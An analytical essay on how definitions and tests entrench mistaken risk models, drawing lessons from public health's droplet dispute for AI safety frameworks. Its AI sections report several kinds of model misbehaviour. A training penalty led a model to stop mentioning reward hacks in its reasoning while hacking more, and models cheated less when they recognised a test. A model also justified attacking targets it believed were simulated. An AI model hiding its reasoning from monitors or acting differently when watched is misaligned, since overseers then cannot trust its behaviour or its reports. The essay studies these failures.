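Later work showed that the effect is fragile. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that it appears only when the problem is hard, meaning few scientists, small samples and little difference between the options. If the two doctors in the example had each treated 100 patients, the chance of both giving up after pooling their results would have been about 0.1%, so they would have had little reason to work apart. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed the model's assumptions about how scientists interact and choose between theories, and found that the effect of closer connections depended heavily on the circumstances.

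AI evaluators may sometimes face the hard version of the problem, because only a few teams study any one model and the failures that matter most are rare. It could then help for two teams to write down their diagnoses of an incident before reading each other's. But these models of scientific communities do not justify a developer withholding its transcripts. Zollman's scientists share less, but each can still run experiments, whereas outsiders without access to an AI model cannot test it. Selective sharing is worse still. James Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner used a similar model but added a propagandist who passed on only those genuine results that favoured one side. The scientists could still reach the truth while the policymakers who listened to the propagandist became confident of the opposite.

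## How a mistaken model becomes built into tests and rules

A propagandist hides contrary results by choosing which ones to pass on. An institution can lose sight of contrary evidence without anyone hiding it, if its risk model determines which results people produce in the first place. Entrenchment is the building of a risk model into definitions, tests and rules until contrary evidence is hard to produce or to notice. It usually happens in steps:

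1. An institution accepts a risk model, such as the view that a disease spreads by large drops.
2. Staff turn the model into a definition. They might count any infection within two metres as droplet spread.
3. The definition enters tests and rules. Investigators sort cases by distance, and hospitals issue masks on the same basis.
4. The tests produce little evidence against the model, because every infection at close range goes into the records as another case of droplet spread.

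A newcomer who checks those records will find strong support for the model, even if nobody has ever turned a critic away.

### Chapin's campaign against infected air

For most of history, doctors believed that "miasma", or foul air, spread many diseases. In the 19th century, researchers found that cholera spreads through water, childbed fever on doctors' hands and malaria through mosquitoes. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the droplet model to the reaction against miasma theory that followed. The team of 23 included Morawska, Li, Greenhalgh and other participants in the COVID-19 dispute, so their judgements about motives and blame call for some caution. But they looked for studies that contradicted their account, and readers can judge the old experiments for themselves.

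Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued in *The Sources and Modes of Infection* (1910) that people mostly catch diseases from other people, by touch or at close quarters. This was an advance on blaming dust and sewer gas, and Chapin had reduced infections in a new hospital by concentrating on precautions against contact infection. But he found it impossible to teach people these precautions while they were "firmly convinced that the air is the chief vehicle of infection". He therefore had a practical reason to want airborne infection to be unimportant.

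Chapin knew of evidence for airborne infection. In 1905 the microbiologist M. H. Gordon, who was investigating influenza among British members of parliament, gargled with an easily recognised red bacterium and recited Shakespeare in the empty House of Commons. The bacterium grew on some of his collecting plates more than 21 metres away. Chapin accepted that airborne infection could explain why people close to a patient fall ill, but he thought a spray of visible drops explained it better. He wrote that there was no evidence that air mattered much for most common diseases, and concluded that doctors could discard airborne infection as a working hypothesis. He left the question open only for tuberculosis.

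Specialists then adopted Chapin's guess as a definition, treating infection at close range as proof of infection by drops, although nobody had tested this. Chapin became president of the American Public Health Association in 1927, and according to Jimenez and colleagues his views still dominated epidemiology at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in the 1980s.

### Experiments built on the droplet model

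In the 1930s William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, and his wife Mildred, a physician, studied airborne infection with better methods. William worked out that drops larger than about 100 microns (a tenth of a millimetre) reach the ground before they dry, while smaller ones dry in the air and float. They also installed ultraviolet lamps high up in school classrooms to kill germs in rising air, and cases of measles and chickenpox fell sharply. Critics accused them of reviving the miasma theory.

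Trials of the lamps in other schools gave mixed results. Jimenez and colleagues attribute this to children at those schools also sharing air elsewhere, such as on school buses without lamps. This explanation preserves the Wellses' theory by rejecting an auxiliary assumption, but it can be tested. If it is right, the lamps should work best where children meet only in the classroom.

Alexander Langmuir, who directed epidemiology at the CDC from 1949 to 1969, had worked on preventing disease in the US military during the Second World War. In one study, he and his collaborators reduced crowding in barracks, which they thought could settle how soldiers were infecting one another. They expected this to help if the infection spread by droplets and to make no difference if it was airborne. Illness fell, and they took the result as support for droplet spread. But aerosols are also densest near the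 person who breathes them out, so both models predicted the fall, and the result barely favored one over the other. Improving the ventilation without moving the beds would have been a much better test.

Tuberculosis was the first major natural disease that modern specialists accepted as airborne, and it took an extraordinary experiment to persuade them. William Wells, Robert Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three animals a month became infected. No animals became infected in a control group whose air had passed under ultraviolet light. The team reported these results in 1962.

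Specialists did not ask for comparable proof of droplet spread. A review published in 2020 found no direct evidence that large drops are the route of transmission for any disease. Measles and chickenpox were accepted as airborne only in the 1980s, after investigators documented infections between people who had never been in the same room. Most public health institutions still described measles as a droplet disease in 1985. In 2020, officials used measles as their standard when they argued that an airborne virus would spread like it, although their own profession had misclassified the disease for decades.

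Even a clear exception might not change the general rule. In 1970, investigators of a smallpox outbreak in Germany ruled out every route except the air, though they admitted having been "initially prejudiced" against that possibility. Specialists accepted that smallpox had spread through the air in that outbreak, but they called the outbreak unique and went on treating smallpox as a droplet disease.

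### The five-micron boundary

Health agencies also misplaced the boundary between drops that fall and particles that float. In July 2020 the WHO put it at 5 microns, but Wells had put it at about 100 microns. A particle 100 microns across has 8,000 times the volume of one 5 microns across.

Katherine Randall, one of Jimenez's co-authors, worked with other researchers to trace the error to the 1960s. Tuberculosis was then the only disease widely accepted as airborne. Its bacteria have to get deep into the lungs to cause infection, and only particles smaller than about 5 microns can get that far. Specialists apparently mistook this limit for the largest size that stays in the air.

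| Diameter | What the particle does | Label under the 5-micron rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 microns | Floats, and can reach the deepest part of the lungs | Airborne |
| 5 to 30 microns | Can float for more than a minute | Droplet |
| 30 to 100 microns | Settles faster, but people nearby can inhale it | Droplet |
| 100 to 300 microns | Too big to inhale, and too light to cross the gap between two people talking | Droplet |
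| Over 300 microns | Can fly from one talking person to another's face | Droplet |

During a conversation, only the particles in the last row behave as the droplet model describes. But under the rule, an investigator who found virus in floating 20-micron particles would have recorded this as evidence of droplet spread. Wells had published the correct figure in 1934, and the CDC's own occupational medicine branch had it on its website.

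### Aerosol-generating procedures

The list of "aerosol-generating procedures" began as a reasonable precaution. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, some hospital staff caught the disease while performing these procedures. The evidence that the procedures had caused these infections was weak, but providing respirators for a few dangerous tasks was affordable.

The list also implied that other tasks did not need respirators. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers found that breathing, talking and coughing release more aerosol than many of the listed procedures. Few people had had reason to compare them before, because the rules already treated ordinary breathing as safe. If a nurse fell ill after washing a coughing patient, an investigator following the rules would look for a lapse in hygiene or a contact outside work, because washing a patient was not a listed procedure.

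The droplet model also lasted because the advice based on it worked fairly well. Keeping away from a patient reduces exposure to aerosols as well as to drops, much as the Romans reduced malaria by draining swamps without knowing that mosquitoes spread it. Many infection specialists also worked in well-ventilated modern hospitals, where there was less airborne infection for them to notice. The model did the most harm when officials used it to choose new precautions. Jimenez and colleagues write that billions of dollars were spent on plastic barriers for schools, where opening windows might have worked better.

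Existing rules also made changing a definition more expensive. Calling a disease "airborne" can require hospitals to provide respirators and special isolation rooms. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that health agencies avoided the word partly because they feared the budgetary and legal consequences. British officials deny that shortages influenced their advice. But when a scientific term triggers expensive rules, deciding whether it applies also affects budgets.

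### Changing one's mind and saying so

In *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* (2022), risk communication specialist Peter Sandman offers five reasons for the WHO's delay. The first is that the WHO sees its role on scientific questions as certifying what most experts already think, so its statements lag behind new research. Sandman considers this defensible because other bodies can promote minority opinions. But he argues that an institution that speaks only once experts agree has a special duty to say so quickly when those experts turn out to be wrong.

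Sandman's other reasons concern how the WHO communicates. Like many health bodies, it finds it hard to admit uncertainty, and it tends to choose messages that support its policies. It also feared looking alarmist. In 2009 it had declared a swine flu pandemic that proved mild, and European politicians accused it of exaggerating the danger to help drug companies. A virus that hangs in the air is more frightening than one people can wash off their hands. Sandman thinks the WHO was so determined not to cause undue alarm again that it reassured people too much.

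His remaining reason is that the WHO is reluctant to acknowledge when expert opinion has changed. He regards reluctance to change one's mind as ordinary human bias, but reluctance to tell people about the change as culpable. Officials who still believe the old model need better evidence, while those who have privately abandoned it need to be able to admit a mistake without losing their authority.

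There is some evidence that the WHO was reluctant to say what it believed. Jimenez and colleagues quote a senior WHO official who told an interviewer in about spring 2021 that the organisation was promoting ventilation because "this virus can be airborne" but avoided using the word. The WHO put "airborne" on its public page that December. Sandman adds that the date of the last update may be the only clue that the WHO has changed such a page. His wife and colleague, Jody Lanard, drafted the WHO's 2005 guidelines on communicating during outbreaks. Member states adopted five of her six recommendations and rejected the one about acknowledging and apologising for mistakes.

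Sandman wrote from long experience, without inside knowledge of the WHO's discussions in 2020. Each of his five reasons would lead to slow, grudging change, so the public timeline cannot show which mattered most. Dated minutes could show this if they recorded officials agreeing on airborne spread months before announcing it.

### Thresholds that outlive their reasons

AI safety institutions are young, but they have already written many definitions into tests and rules. The thresholds in safety frameworks are an example. A developer can't directly measure how much harm a model would add to the world, so as a proxy it tests for an ability that it expects to lead to harm, such as helping novices make biological weapons.

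Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show what the proxy leaves out. For each way of causing harm, they estimate:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is this figure with AI minus the same figure without it. A test of a model's abilities mostly provides evidence about the chance of success. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a weapon, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. AI then adds 0.09 successes a year. If 1,000 people try, AI adds 0.9, although the model's test score is the same. If suppliers of biological materials introduce checks that stop 90 of the original 100, AI adds 0.009. A threshold that was sensible in the first case would be too lax in the second and too strict in the third.

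Few companies have committed to watching for such changes. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve developers at 10% or below on monitoring risk factors outside their models, such as attackers' abilities. They also scored whether developers had justified their thresholds by showing that the attached safeguards would keep the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and six developers scored 10% or less. The review covered Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. A low-scoring developer's thresholds may still be right, but outsiders cannot tell which facts would make them wrong.

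Replacing the wording with a number would not yet solve the problem, because Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold when they applied their method to biological weapons. Trials of how much AI helps novices can improve estimates of how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not of how many people will try.

A list of risk categories can also entrench a mistaken model, because staff design tests for the listed dangers and then learn mainly about those. All twelve developers scored between 0% and 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk they had not yet identified. A developer can also drop a category from its list. Anthropic's 2025 framework described cyberattacks as a possible serious risk whose threshold was still unclear. According to Anterola and colleagues, the February 2026 version dropped the category without settling the question, although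 the company kept testing for it.

The reason for a threshold probably no longer applies when specialists argue about whether a model has crossed it but agree that the answer would not change how dangerous they think the model is. A developer could notice this earlier by recording the assumptions behind each threshold, such as how many people have the skill and intent to misuse a model, and checking whether those assumptions are still true.

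### A penalty that hid the behaviour

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations, calls the chance to monitor chains of thought a "unique opportunity" for safety. A developer may want to penalise a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, but the model could learn to stop writing about it and continue to cheat.

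Google applied such a penalty by accident. A training penalty for reward hacking also fell on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The company analysed the run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
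| Features of its solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A team that searched the reasoning for signs of cheating would have concluded that the penalty was working very well. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the total number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). Mentioned hacks became only about 10% rarer, so much of the 61% fall must have come from the model describing them in fewer or different words.

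Google also did a similar run in which the grading process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and the amount of writing about hacks stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from one pair of runs. The run was also small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

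A developer can detect this failure by measuring the behaviour in two ways, one that the penalty affects and one that it doesn't. If a model mentions cheating less often in its reasoning but a separate check of its finished work finds as much cheating as before, the penalty has only hidden the problem. Anthropic's monitor, which treated as true Mythos 5's claims that its targets were simulated, also did better when it judged actions without the reasoning.

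The same worry applies to models that can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew it when Google released the model because no test for the ability existed yet. Before there was a test, a safety team that assumed models could not easily disguise their reasoning would have found no evidence against that assumption.

### Models that recognise tests

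A model shows evaluation awareness when it identifies its situation as a test, correctly or not. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safe in the tests it recognises, so it will appear safer as it gets better at recognising them.

AISI has worked on the problem since at least November 2025, when it described a tool it had built to make its test environments more like real workplaces. In April 2026, it reported that an AI agent inside one of its sealed environments had identified AISI by name despite AISI's countermeasures. The same month, it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI warned readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because models were becoming more aware of being tested.

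In May 2026 AISI predicted that AI systems would become harder to oversee. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

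That figure alone does not show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test in real conversations. If it did so in 90% of them, its suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.07, so it could hardly tell the difference, whereas at 10% the ratio would be 9.6. Even a model that recognised every test could still act the same way in tests and in real use.

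Anthropic's investigators looked for such an effect using tools that read a model's internal activity. They judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A critic writing as "cheema" complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. This awareness could make behaviour better or worse. A model that thinks someone is grading its honesty may behave better, but Mythos 5 used its belief that its targets were simulated to justify attacking them.

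*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment by an independent tester that measured the effect more directly. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs on a task that invited cheating. When the tester added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7% of runs. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

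Fable 5.2 had also seemed remarkably honest on a wider set of tasks designed as traps, where it cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Its lower rate of cheating on the trap tasks may therefore have come partly from recognising them as traps. The work took a couple of days and the large effect comes from one environment, so it justifies a bigger study more than a firm conclusion.

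Evaluators can look for a difference in behaviour between versions of a task that are identical except for clues that it is a test. If the difference is small, a good score probably reflects how the model behaves outside the test as well. Even 34% may underestimate the rate for Fable 5.2 in real use, because the version without the extra line was also artificial and the model may sometimes have guessed this. Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

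### The case for stable definitions and tests

Old definitions and tests can hide a mistake, but an institution that revised them constantly could no longer compare results over time. In 2026 AISI found that giving agents more computing power in a test changes how capable they appear and how fast the best models seem to be improving. An evaluator who raised the computing limit partway through a series of tests could mistake the effect for a sudden advance in AI.

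Stable wording also makes it harder for a company to weaken a commitment unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues keep their scoring method fixed so that they can track each company from one framework to the next. When a company has to revise a commitment, publishing a list of the changes and the reasons for them also makes any weakening easier to notice.

Anterola and colleagues want developers to adopt the same minimum thresholds and measure them the same way, though each company could still be stricter. A model could now reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's describes what the model can do and DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. Common thresholds would make it easier to compare companies and harder to play them off against one another. But if the thresholds were wrong, developers could all make the same mistake, as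 health agencies around the world did when they adopted the 5-micron boundary.

An institution can keep most of the benefit of a stable test by running the old and new versions together for a while. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs on an old test and would misbehave in 30% on a more realistic new one. If its successor misbehaves in 20% of runs on the new test, it misbehaves a third less often than the first model would have. But a team that gave the first model only the old test and the successor only the new one would see the rate double. To detect the improvement, the team would have to give both tests to at least one of the models.

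Keeping the original observations along with the labels also helps. A scientist who recorded each particle's diameter, rather than only the label "droplet", can reclassify it when the boundary moves from 5 microns to 100. Similarly, AI evaluators who keep full transcripts can regrade old runs when a definition changes, although regrading will not reveal behaviour that the old tests gave a model no chance to show.

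## When evidence suggests a risk was overstated

Tests and rules can entrench an overestimate of a risk as well as an underestimate. When evidence suggests that an institution overstated a risk, it faces pressure both to keep the warning and to drop it. Staff who gave the warning may lose standing, and perhaps funding, if they withdraw it. Officials who relax a rule too early will get the blame for any accident, while few people will thank them for relaxing it at the right time. Both groups may therefore keep a false warning in place. But a company saves money when it concludes that its product is safer than it thought, and a government that wants the industry to grow may welcome the same conclusion, so either may drop a warning that was correct.

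A long period without harm is weak evidence that a risk was overstated. Suppose a company filters its chatbot's answers about dangerous germs, and over the next three years nobody uses the chatbot to make a weapon. This is likely if the danger was never real, but also if it was real and the filters worked. Better evidence comes from experiments that leave out the precaution, for example by giving people AI models with the filters switched off.

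### The laboratory trial of 2025

By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR (2026) by a co-author of the later laboratory trial. Developers could use such tests to help rule out danger only while models scored below experts. But a high score did not show that a beginner could achieve anything in a laboratory with a model's help.

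The improvement that AI brings to people's performance, which researchers call "uplift", was large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered about 17% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for novices who had only the internet. On a difficult virology test, average scores were 28% with AI and 5% with only the internet.

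From June to August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether this advantage carried over to physical work. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 76 people in one group could use the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end.

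Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. There were five tasks:

1. Measure small volumes of liquid accurately.
2. Keep human cells alive and growing.
3. Assemble pieces of DNA.
4. Produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy.
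5. Measure a quantity of RNA.

Tasks 2 to 4 stand in for the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. They fitted this pooled model after seeing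 that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had chosen in advance.

### How much the trial ruled out

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, against 12% without it, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The virologists were furthest off, forecasting 40% with AI and 30% without it.

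The trial is very strong evidence against an effect that large. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The observed counts are about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds, using the baseline success rate that best fits the counts in each case. That is weak evidence against a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

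One result gave some reason for more concern. More than half the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet for help. Experts had expected this to be hard for beginners because it depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and can't easily get from a text. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is poor protection. However, the trial left out several obstacles a real attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project.

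### Why the novices failed

There are two main explanations for the low success rate with AI. Participants may have lacked tacit knowledge that no chatbot could supply, in which case better models might add little. Alternatively, the chatbots may have given them bad advice, and the trial's results would then stop being reassuring as models improve.

Working with the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) compared the explanations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* using participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. They focused on how participants chose which pieces of DNA to assemble, a step that requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

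| Stage of the DNA task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 56 people had chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. In the new count, 29 had chosen correctly, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So bad choices at the planning stage caused many of the failures that had looked like clumsiness at the bench. With better advice, the others would probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The reanalysis suggests how much those mistakes mattered, and Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of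 them.

Newer models still have trouble planning this kind of work. In October 2026, *BenchBench-Cloning* tested whether models could design complete procedures for assembling DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of 50, but a novice would have to recognise which attempt was right. Most of the failures were errors that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check, rather than gaps in basic knowledge, which suggests that a user's own judgement still matters.

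The obvious next step is to repeat the laboratory trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a study as future work. Meanwhile, Anthropic has run trials in which people write plans without carrying them out. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the company's results, virology plans averaged 4.3 critical failures when written with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete procedure. The improvement with Mythos Preview is fairly large, but Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, so a difference of about one failure may mean little. These trials also can't show whether people could carry out a better plan.

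### How forecasters and developers responded

Parry and colleagues told 65 of the forecasters the trial's results, then asked them again for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a sensible response to a result that contradicted their predictions about novices in 2025 but was weaker evidence about other attackers or later models.

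The METR essay also describes the change in risk estimates as modest. Its author warns that the trial may have understated what AI can do for a determined user, because 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. Timing is another problem, since companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. The essay proposes two such trials a year and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million, similar to that of some written tests.

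Developers did not conclude from the trial that the risk was gone. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not cross the company's threshold for novel ones. It called the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, the company reached the same two conclusions about Opus 5.5 and released it with the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

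Anthropic did loosen those safeguards in one respect. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, while still barring dangerous areas such as virology and toxicology. It did this to stop blocking harmless work, not because it had concluded that biological weapons were less of a threat. A company can correct an overly broad precaution without changing its estimate of the danger.

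### Persuasion

OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers. The company could not release a model if its ability to change people's minds reached the "High" level even with safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The new version tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either too sudden or too hard to reverse for society to deal with afterwards. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through measures including rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These reasons do not include a finding that AI was less persuasive than the company had feared.

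Strong evidence on that question came later, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The study compared their results with those of people who had chatted about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

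Debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them were still less persuasive than it was. The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it take as long to reply. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from making many factual claims quickly. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

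AI also increased donations to charity. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But by September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

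How much these results matter depends on the risk model. They are weak evidence on whether everyday chatbots will quietly shift public opinion, because the researchers told the AI to argue for a set position in every conversation. If the concern is that campaigns or fraudsters will use AI to persuade people, the debating experiments show that AI can do the persuading. Fading effects offer little protection when a voter decides the next day or a victim sends money at once. Getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and that few people would give a stranger's chatbot that much attention without being paid.

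Some developers still measure persuasion-related abilities. Anthropic tests how well its models can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation, which covers more of the steps to harm than a single conversation does. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was better at this than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

### The rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

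In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to pause, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made the promise more conditional. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay a model only if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

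Anthropic's main reason concerns other companies. Anterola and colleagues quote it as describing safety as "a collective action problem", because the total risk depends on what several developers do. Under the earlier rule for taking precautions, this reason concerns how much a pause would achieve, not how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be. If five developers contribute equally to a risk, a pause by all of them might remove the whole risk, but a pause by one would remove at most a fifth of it. If that company would lose as much by pausing alone as by pausing with the others, the danger would have to be five times as probable to justify pausing alone.

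This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out how a promise influences other companies. Several published their own frameworks after Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023. A company that keeps a promise to its own disadvantage may persuade its rivals or a government to adopt the same rule, and dropping the promise may make this less likely. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause.

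Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Others have focused on what Anthropic removed from the text, including the unresolved category for cyberattacks. Supporters could reply that a promise Anthropic did not expect to keep would have misled people, and that outsiders can learn more from the new risk reports than from the old policy.

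Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its August 2026 risk report put the risk at "low" instead of "very low" because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. The change shows that the company can still report bad news about its own models, but not that worse news would lead it to stop.

### A test for correction and retreat

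An institution may loosen a rule because it has learned something or because it has given in to pressure. The looser rule alone does not show which. The following questions look for things that are more likely if the institution has learned something:

1. **Did it name the contrary evidence?** An institution that changed its mind because of a finding can usually say which one.
2. **Was the evidence discriminating?** The finding should be much more likely if the danger is small than if it is large.
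3. **Would the opposite result have tightened the rule?** An institution that would have ignored bad news did not learn from the good news.
4. **Did outsiders see the data?** If they did, they can check the answers to the other questions.

The third question follows from probability theory. Suppose a company puts the probability of a danger at 20% and commissions a trial. It thinks there is a 75% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower its estimate to 10%. To be consistent, it must expect an alarming result to raise its estimate to 50%, because 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. If the company would dismiss an alarming result by blaming a bad study, it can't consistently lower its estimate after a reassuring one. The best evidence that it would accept either result is a statement, made before the trial, of what each result would change.

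A revision can fail this test and still be right, since an institution under pressure may drop a warning that happens to be false. The test also has to allow for rules that change for reasons other than the size of the danger. An institution that relaxes a precaution because of its cost should present evidence about that cost, and should not suggest that the danger has shrunk.

| | Lower estimates of biological risk | Removal of persuasion | Rewritten scaling policy |
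|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence named? | Yes, the 2025 trial | No, only criteria and other ways of handling it | No, the main reason was competition |
| Discriminating? | Yes for a large effect in 2025, only weakly for a doubling | Nothing to assess | Nothing to assess on the size of the danger |
| Would the opposite result have tightened it? | Forecasters said their estimates would rise | Not through the new framework | Unclear |
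| Did outsiders see the data? | Much of it, including chats and notebooks | Not for the decision itself | The policy is public, but the risk reports contain redactions |

The forecasters' revision is a clear case of correction because they recorded their predictions before they knew the results, and most of those who changed their estimates moved them in the direction the evidence pointed. They also said that if a future trial found a worse result, with 25% of people succeeding with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. Developers have made no comparable public commitment about their safeguards. For Anthropic's looser biology filters, the relevant evidence would be how many harmless and harmful requests the old filters blocked, and how many harmful ones the new filters let through.

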